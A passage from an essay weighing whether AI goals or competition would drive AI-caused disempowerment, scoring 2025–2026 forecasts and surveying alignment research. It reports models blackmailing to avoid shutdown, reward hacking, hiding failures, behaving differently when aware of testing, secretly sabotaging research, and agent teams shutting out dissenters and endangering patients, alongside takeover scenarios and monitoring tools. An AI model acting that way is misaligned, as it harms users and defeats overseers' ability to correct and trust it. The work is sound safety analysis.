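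Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Developers might instill the right goals early, before a system is clever enough to benefit from hiding the wrong ones. But he thought influence-seeking could arise at any scale where people keep what works, including when engineers adjust an automated company piece by piece. The systems would behave well as long as people could recover from a widespread failure. After that, a war or a major cyberattack might cause a few systems to fail, which would push others into unfamiliar conditions where they failed too. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending, in which generals give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

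Here competition explains why the influence-seekers exist and have so much responsibility, and their goals explain how they use it. Critch quotes a smaller example from the research group AI Impacts, in which Bob uses a slightly misaligned AI to build a great business and the AI gains influence over the future. The harm requires both Bob's willingness to accept that trade and the AI's aims.

One or a few systems could also take control of a process that began without them. In the fastest version of the production web, dozens of automated organisations start by reacting separately to the market, brokering business deals for a commission. Within months, some of them run anonymous news sites that favour their own interests, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. By the second year, three of the organisations are covering the Earth with factories and,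 like states, have agreed to divide it among themselves to avoid a war.

The same thing could happen without factories. In the twenty-year country, competition leads ministries to hand over budgets, regulations and hiring, often to whichever system is cheapest. Suppose that by year nineteen one company's AI does all three jobs. It hasn't broken into any systems, and officials granted each of its permissions for a good reason. If it has a lasting goal of its own, that goal now affects the whole country. Replacing it with a different AI could now change a great deal, if any official still had the authority to do it. In year five, the same replacement would have changed very little, because the ministries would still have been competing.

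## Which view has predicted events better so far?

Once we know how the story of the twenty-year country ends, we can explain it convincingly by either competition or an AI's goals. Comparing people's predictions with what happened later is a fairer test, but neither view leads to a prediction without added assumptions. The actor view, for instance, gives no dates unless we also assume how soon AI systems will be capable enough to get their way. Carlsmith considered systems that developers might build by 2070, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. The process view is just as flexible about timing. Critch imagined automated companies dividing up the Earth within two years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

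A failed forecast may discredit only an assumption added to a view, such as how fast AI will progress. If AI progress stalled for ten years, the AI Futures Project's dates would be wrong, but the goals of some later AI could still decide the outcome.

### Giving credit fairly

An event favours one view only if it was more likely on that view than on the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the views change by this factor:

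P(event, if the actor view is right) ÷ P(event, if the process view is right)

If an event was 80% likely under both views, we learn nothing about which view is right when it happens, however impressive the forecast was. If it was 80% likely under one view and 20% likely under the other, the odds shift fourfold toward the first view.

People seldom state such probabilities in advance, and it is easy to invent them afterwards. When an AI company abandons a safety promise, someone who holds the process view can blame competition, but if the company had kept its promise, the same person could have said that competition was not yet fierce enough. We can avoid giving credit for such explanations by using only statements dated before the events they predict and asking what would have counted against each.

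Two documents from April 2025 are especially useful for this comparison. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which an American company automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI systems with their own goals take over. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks later. In November 2025 both groups set out their shared predictions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and events that both groups expected can't favour either view.

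Neither document represents its view perfectly. *AI 2027* includes a race between companies and between countries, so some of its correct predictions would also support the process view. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about competition than Critch is.

*AI 2027* is easier to score than Narayanan and Kapoor's view because it contains many dates and figures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. They also wrote that a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they predict slow effects rather than slow research. This position is consistent, but it means that capability breakthroughs, the most common kind of AI news, can't count against it.

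In *Common Ground*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view of AI as normal technology will have failed if "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans, is built and deployed within a decade. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

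| Matter | What holders of the actor view said | What holders of the process view said | By late 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of capabilities | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 in *AI 2027* | Tests may fall quickly, but AI is nowhere close to improving itself | Somewhat slower than *AI 2027* at first, then perhaps faster | Fast growth, but neither view |
| Speed of economic effects | Gradual until strong AGI, then very fast | Decades | Record revenue, but no large effect on output or employment | Neither yet |
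| Conduct of developers | One company leads by months and automates its research | Companies that hold back alone fall behind, so they stop | Rapid automation, a close race and a dropped pledge | Process view |
| Conduct of AI systems | Training produces drives that nobody chose | Critch's argument works with loyal or disloyal AI | Some unchosen goals in tests, but no proof of lasting ones | Actor view, slightly |

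### Growth of capabilities

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with the results and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted improvement. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one separately gives a mean of 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern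 computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. That choice lowered their score, which is somewhat reassuring, since they were grading their own predictions.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, argued in 2025 that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than the scenario predicted because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Someone who holds the process view might emphasise the same kinds of friction. A year later, one of the company's forecasters nonetheless wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

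Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their forecasts in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward their forecasts for the automation of coding by more than a year. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as their scenario.

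Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after spending eleven weeks inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2⁰˒⁸, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the same figure and calculate that it puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

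METR's estimate is far less certain than the grades for 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

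Even so, the estimate counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 claim that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. People still direct Anthropic's research, but if AI is responsible for most of a doubling in its speed, the claim was too strong.

*AI 2027* deserves only part of the credit, because both groups had signed a similar prediction in Asterisk. They said that until strong AGI arrived, automating part of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold.

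Both groups also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is a special case because proofs don't need experiments. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that knowledge often grows only as fast as people can run experiments, such as drug trials. That would explain why AI made these discoveries in mathematics first, but neither group had predicted that it would.

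Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and this has held so far. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had roughly matched superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, but had not clearly beaten them. This comparison is indirect because, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects, the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones. A clear win for AI over a well-equipped human team on the same questions would refute the prediction.

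Most other forecasters expected slower progress than either group did. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054.

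Todd's title fairly summarizes these forecasts, but other samples are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Experts don't always beat superforecasters either. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

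### Speed of economic effects

The two groups made nearly the same economic prediction for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, to take decades. They point out that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, agrees that AI will spread gradually until strong AGI exists, but rejects the idea that advanced AI would still be slow to spread after that.

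AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* suggests that the acceleration in revenue may be temporary, and that coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to attract a wave of new customers. However, $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

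If AI raises output, software should be among the first fields to show it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because writing code is only one step in making a product that people use.

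*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra changes were therefore not obviously worse, but developers under such an order may also split their work into smaller pieces, so a count of changes can't show whether customers got twice as much.

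Employment has changed slowly even in a job that seems easy to automate. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that the number of call centre workers is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At that rate, about 2% a year, the workforce would take about 35 years to halve, though a system that could handle nearly every call might make the decline much faster. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

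*When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) describes AI as a "rounding error" in everyday life outside work, where most people know it as a better search engine or a way to make amusing pictures. This suggests that no general personal assistant had caught on by September 2026, although one could work well without having caught on yet.

Events so far have therefore been consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but this is weak evidence for it. The forecast covers decades, so twenty months could hardly have disproved it, and their main opponents expected much the same for this period.

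### Conduct of AI developers

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a constant bias in the ratings could hardly explain such a large increase.

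In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor took the launch of GPT-5 as a sign that AI companies were starting to see the hard work of building products, rather than a race to superintelligence, as their path to success. Companies did build products, but Anthropic also automated its research quickly, so *AI 2027* was more accurate on this point.

AI 2027 overestimated the top company's lead, however. It predicted a lead of three to nine months, but in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the lead among American companies at no more than two months. This error matters for the actor view because one AI system can decide the outcome alone only if it is far ahead of its rivals. When several companies are almost level, each has to watch the others, as the process view would predict.

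Competition also made promises harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics later cited this decision in a public statement, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Critch's 2021 argument implies that such promises will not last when a company makes them alone. Anthropic still says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and argues for a pause that others could verify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company thus resembles the boards that dropped their reviews in the twenty-year country.

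This is the best evidence for the process view from this period. The view would have lost support if Anthropic had kept its commitments and stayed level with its rivals, or if the other leading companies had made and kept the same commitments. But the evidence is one decision by one company, and if the motive was to earn more for investors, the decision would fit the tool view just as well. Many people who hold the actor view also expected companies to race. So the decision favours the process view mainly as an account of why developers act as they do, and is weaker evidence about what will determine the final outcome.

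Anthropic's treatment of METR is harder to classify. It let outside evaluators in for eleven weeks, which a company that thought only about winning would have had little reason to do. But it said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so competition still limited what the public could learn.

### Conduct of AI systems

*AI 2027* describes a model in late 2025 that often tells researchers what they want to hear. In staged demonstrations, it tries to get better ratings by hiding evidence that it has failed a task. The scenario predicted no incident in ordinary use as extreme as those involving Microsoft's Sydney in 2023. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, accept that this prediction may have been too optimistic, because in July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly provoked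 it.

Later experiments, such as those on o3's pursuit of high scores and on false labels for refusals, support the idea that training can produce aims that no developer chose. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect misalignment, agreeing in *Common Ground* that it will continue, often in ways that tests don't detect. Critch's argument applies whether or not AI systems are loyal, so the systems' behavior can't easily refute it.

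These results count more against the tool view, which implies that an AI's harmful acts should reflect the purposes of the people using it. They also support the actor view slightly, because its holders had predicted that AI would have goals nobody chose for it. If highly capable agents had shown no sign of such goals, the argument that AI might seek power would have lost one of its premises. But the experiments have not shown goals that last across many kinds of task and survive attempts to change them.

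### Does fast progress support the actor view?

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale. The actor view is a separate claim about what causes the outcome. Yet people often treat rapid progress as support for those who fear AI with goals of its own, because the AI Futures Project predicted both.

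Fast progress may leave the balance between the views unchanged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose fast progress has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, AI systems' goals have a 20% chance of deciding the outcome, and competition among many parties has a 30% chance. If progress is slow, neither will decide it.

| | AI goals decide the outcome | Competition decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
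| Before we know how fast progress is | 6% | 9% |
| After we learn that it is fast | 20% | 30% |

Both dangers become more than three times as likely, which is good reason to worry more. But competition is still one and a half times as likely as AI goals to decide the outcome. Fast progress is evidence only against the expectation of slow progress, which people with either view can hold.

The causes of the acceleration don't favour the actor view either. Anthropic uses Claude for research because it speeds up the work, and its rivals have the same reason to use their own models. If Anthropic replaced Claude with another equally capable model, its research would probably speed up by about as much. In Critch's terms, the process would be robust to a change of agent. It would no longer be robust if a model secretly hindered research it disliked, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in a simulated company.

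Faster progress makes one condition of the actor view easier to meet, because a two-month lead becomes a larger gap in capability. A close race in 2026 might stop being close even if the gap in months stayed the same. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within about a year. Such a system's goals could still explain a catastrophe only if they were lasting and conflicted with ours.

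### What would separate the views?

Some forecasts will soon be easy to check. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. By the end of 2028, at least one group may have to revise its forecasts substantially, but the outcome will mostly settle a dispute about speed.

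The following observations would do more to separate the actor view from the process view:

- **A bank or ministry replaces its AI with an equally capable model from another company.** If its decisions stay much the same, the pressures on the organisation probably explain them. If they shift in a direction that nobody asked for, the models' goals are a better explanation.
- **Copies of a model work for different users on unrelated tasks.** It would favour the actor view if the copies pushed towards the same result against their instructions, especially if some accepted a loss on their own task to achieve it.
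- **Different industries use the same model.** The process view implies that human review will disappear faster where competition is fiercer. If review weakens just as fast in sheltered industries, and the model has been sending managers misleading reports, its conduct becomes the likelier cause.
- **AI takes over most of one company's research.** If that company pulls far ahead, its systems could gain the kind of lead that the actor view usually requires. If rivals stay level, no single system will find it easy to prevail.
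- **Leading developers try to agree on a pause that each can verify.** If they all say they want one but can't make or keep the agreement, this supports the process view. If they agree easily, Critch's argument loses an assumption that it needs.

Other measurements would test how long diffusion takes. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that the normal-technology framework is correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If AI research became fully automated and software releases still grew much more slowly than coding activity, that would support Narayanan's view. If releases, downloads and output in other industries caught up within a year or two, that would suggest the bottlenecks to diffusion are much weaker than he thinks. *The missing quadrant in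 responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and the prospects of self-improvement.

Observers would need to repeat these tests because the results can change over time. In the twenty-year country, for example, replacing an AI system could have had opposite results in year five and year nineteen.

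## What should alignment researchers work on under each view?

Someone who holds the actor view would want researchers to learn how to give an AI system the right aims, and how to tell whether it has them, before one company's system does most of a government's work. In the twenty-year country, this happens by year nineteen.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides this work into four steps. First, developers get a system to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue. Second, they check that it isn't faking good behaviour in those situations. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they have good reason to trust it in dangerous ones. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. Whether good behaviour carries over is especially hard to test, because no developer can safely give a system a real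 chance to seize power.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

In 2025, models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such dilemmas.

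| Extra training | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In the advice examples the AI only advises a person who faces a dilemma, but in the test the AI itself has to act, so the training carried over to a quite different situation. The advice examples also used only one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

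Training directly on imitations of the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The training had mostly removed a symptom that would have alerted researchers to the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, so the reward-seeking seen in o3 needs a separate solution.

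In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

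### Checking what a system is aiming at

Good behaviour in a test proves little if the model has detected that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain tests, but in roughly 8% after Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Such alterations can have side effects, so 8% may not be its real-world rate, but 0% was clearly an underestimate.

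Interpretability studies what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model writes a description of a snapshot of that activity, and another copy receives only the description and reconstructs the snapshot from it. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot, but it doesn't have to be true when read as English. The researchers therefore checked important findings by other methods. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented the situation as a test but did not say so in its output.

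Tools for reading a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human reader to check. His team used to seek a complete account of how a neural network works, but that has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on catching and explaining bad behaviour in present-day models. Anthropic already bases its monitors on tools that translate internal activity, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

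Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. On the actor view, future models are the right ones to worry about, because the argument for that view depends on systems powerful enough to win a conflict with humans.

### Aligned agents in a team

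On the process view, researchers could succeed at all of this and still miss the problem, because they would have studied one system at a time. They also need to study groups of AI systems, the firms that run on them, and the institutions around those firms.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem that had led real companies to break the law, such as how a regional bank could raise its profits. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' work was better for business but worse by the standards of Claude's constitution. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.9 points higher on average, or 2.3 points higher excluding refusals.

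The other agents stopped emailing those that refused and passed their work to agents that were still taking part, so the final proposal mostly reflected the views of willing agents. This is selection pressure inside a single team, and no agent had to intend it.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Even perfect software could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average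 cost to at least $1,445, and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

A single copy of Claude Mythos Preview favored safety much more than a team did. The team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

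Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Programmers assigned one piece of the software often never ran the whole program. When they did see it fail patients, they were more likely to ignore the failure or explain it away. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

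That remedy works because one operator controls all nine agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish this situation from two harder ones. In the first, several organisations deploy agents in a shared marketplace under agreed rules. In the second, agents meet on the open internet, where no one has authority over all of them. Similarly, a company's board in the twenty-year country can appoint a safety lead for the company, but it cannot appoint one for the whole economy.

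### Cooperation between systems with different owners

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems with different owners or goals can reach results that are better for all of them. Allan Dafoe, whose theory of military and economic competition explains why rivals get trapped, also helped found this field, where researchers look for ways out. They often use social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in four such games and compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation.

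A game about climate change shows why counting cooperative acts isn't enough. In the original experiment with people (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), six players each received €40 and could pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a known probability of losing whatever they had kept. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing into a failing fund expects to keep €4 if the probability of loss is 90%, so paying makes sense if the others pay too. At a 10% probability, that player expects to keep €36, and paying makes little sense.

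*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts language models in a game of this kind. Researchers varied the risk, grouped one model with five partners that followed fixed rules, and combined two models in one group. The models cooperated but did not adapt. A model that contributes regardless of what its partners do is easy to exploit, and in a competitive economy its owners would tend to replace it with a less generous one.

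A safer cooperator would commit itself only if the other side did too. In the earlier example, two companies would each do better by building a dangerous AI, whatever the other did. Both build and get 6, although both would get 10 if they held back. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies such games when each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other's code. The paper's program follows one rule: it cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

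Two such programs both hold back when they face each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both programs hold back". If *S* had a proof, each program would find it and hold back, so *S* would be true. That reasoning is provable from the two programs' code, so by the theorem *S* has a proof. Both programs find it, and each company gets 10. Against a program that always builds, there is no proof that both will hold back, so the careful program builds too and gets 6 instead of the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

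No one can prove anything of this kind about a large neural network. Interpretability might be a weaker substitute for proof if two governments could inspect each other's AI systems well enough to trust the systems' commitments. On the actor view, the danger is that AI systems could use the same methods to form the kind of coalition Bostrom described.

### Measuring human influence

Gradual disempowerment is hard to study without a measure of how much influence people have. Political scientists have tried to build one. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about and compared what average earners, the rich and interest groups wanted with what the government did over the next four years. After they allowed for what the rich and interest groups wanted, the wishes of average earners had almost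 no effect on policy.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The cases where they agreed reveal little about who had influence, just as watching a mouse turn left reveals little about what it wants if the cheese is always on the left. Measuring citizens' influence over automated ministries has the same problem. In the twenty-year country the shops are full, so most people get much of what they want. A useful measure would count only cases where citizens want one thing and the ministries' targets favour another.

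People can also lose influence in a single conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so training models on those ratings could make the problem worse even as customers became happier.

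### Would aligned systems solve the rest?

Some researchers think aligning individual systems is enough, because aligned systems would solve the remaining problems for us. Christiano and Shulman argue that honest AI advisers would warn their owners about a ruinous race. AI can also do some of the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods also worked on larger models and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI can devise ways to reduce deception, it might later design inspection treaties or voting systems.

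Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy also supports the claim. A document and a job assignment were enough to make most of the teams about as safe as a single agent. Those changes would have achieved little if the model didn't already tend to protect patients.

However, Chen and colleagues chose faults for which someone had already built a test. An automated researcher can try hundreds of methods against a deception score, but no agreed score exists for citizens' influence, and the dispute over Gilens and Page's data shows how hard it is to make one. The sepsis teams did not reliably correct their own faults, either. The manager could have put one programmer in charge of safety without being told to, yet among teams using the most capable models, those without that instruction missed far more patients.

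A defender can reply that those agents weren't aligned well enough, and that a truly aligned programmer would have tested the whole system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues against the claim, concedes that no study of this kind has shown its agents to be perfectly aligned at the start. But developers have good reason to train agents to stay within their assigned tasks. An agent that exceeds its instructions whenever it foresees harm is close to what people who hold the actor view fear. For the claim to be true, "aligned" has to include knowing when to overstep, which is much harder than making a system do what its user intends.

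Even then, a system aligned with a minister will help the minister, whose goals may differ from what voters want. Aligning individual systems makes the other problems easier to solve, but the evidence from teams suggests that it won't solve them on its own.

### Could alignment speed up the handover?

A more troubling claim is that aligning individual systems makes matters worse, because people hand over more decisions to systems they trust. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Critch argued that companies will pay for much of this work anyway, since an AI that does what its user wants is a better product. Some invented numbers illustrate how a real improvement in alignment could still reduce people's influence.

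| Out of 1,000 decisions | Before better alignment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to AI | 100 | 800 |
| Share of those that go badly | 5% | 0.5% |
| Bad decisions by AI | 5 | 4 |
| Decisions people still make | 900 | 200 |

Someone who counts only bad decisions will see progress, but people will lose most of their influence if, as Kulveit and colleagues think, that influence depends on institutions needing them.

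But competition may force the handover whether or not the systems are trustworthy. The boards in the twenty-year country dropped their reviews because rivals had done so, not because they had been reassured about safety. In that case, alignment barely changes the speed of the handover, and the country is much better off with systems that do what they are told. So the claim that alignment speeds up the handover is strongest where mistrust holds organisations back, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in hospitals and other places where errors have serious consequences. Adoption in those places is also slow enough for people to notice a loss of influence and respond.

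Nobody has measured this effect, but researchers could check whether firms drop human review sooner for models with better safety records. The effect probably also depends on the kind of alignment research. Training a model on imitations of a test makes it look safer than it is and encourages people to trust it too much. Finding that a 0% failure rate hides one of roughly 8% discourages that misplaced trust.

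### Work that is useful under both views

Tools that show what a system is aiming at are useful whichever view is right. An owner needs them to catch a hidden goal, and rival owners need them in order to trust each other's promises. They could also help officials understand the machines they supervise. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a proposal by Been Kim and colleagues, *Agentic Interpretability*, which its subtitle calls a strategy against gradual disempowerment. The model would work out what a person doesn't yet understand about it and explain that in conversation.

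Researchers can also look for both dangers at once by testing whole teams. They could repeat the sepsis task with another company's model in place of some of the programmers. As in the example of a ministry replacing its AI, similar results would point to the way the team divides the work, while a change in the results that nobody asked for would point to the models' goals.

Researchers could also train AI to give honest advice about handing over power. The advice examples that worked so well for Kutasov and colleagues could include one in which a board is considering dropping its reviews. To test the result, researchers would ask a model for advice on many such proposals and count how often it warned the board about losing control. Half of the proposals would give the authority to the model itself, and half to a rival company's model. A model that rarely warned the board would be a poor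 adviser in a race, even if it did not seek power for itself. A model that warned the board only when a rival stood to gain would be showing signs of seeking the authority.

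## What should governments and companies do under each view?

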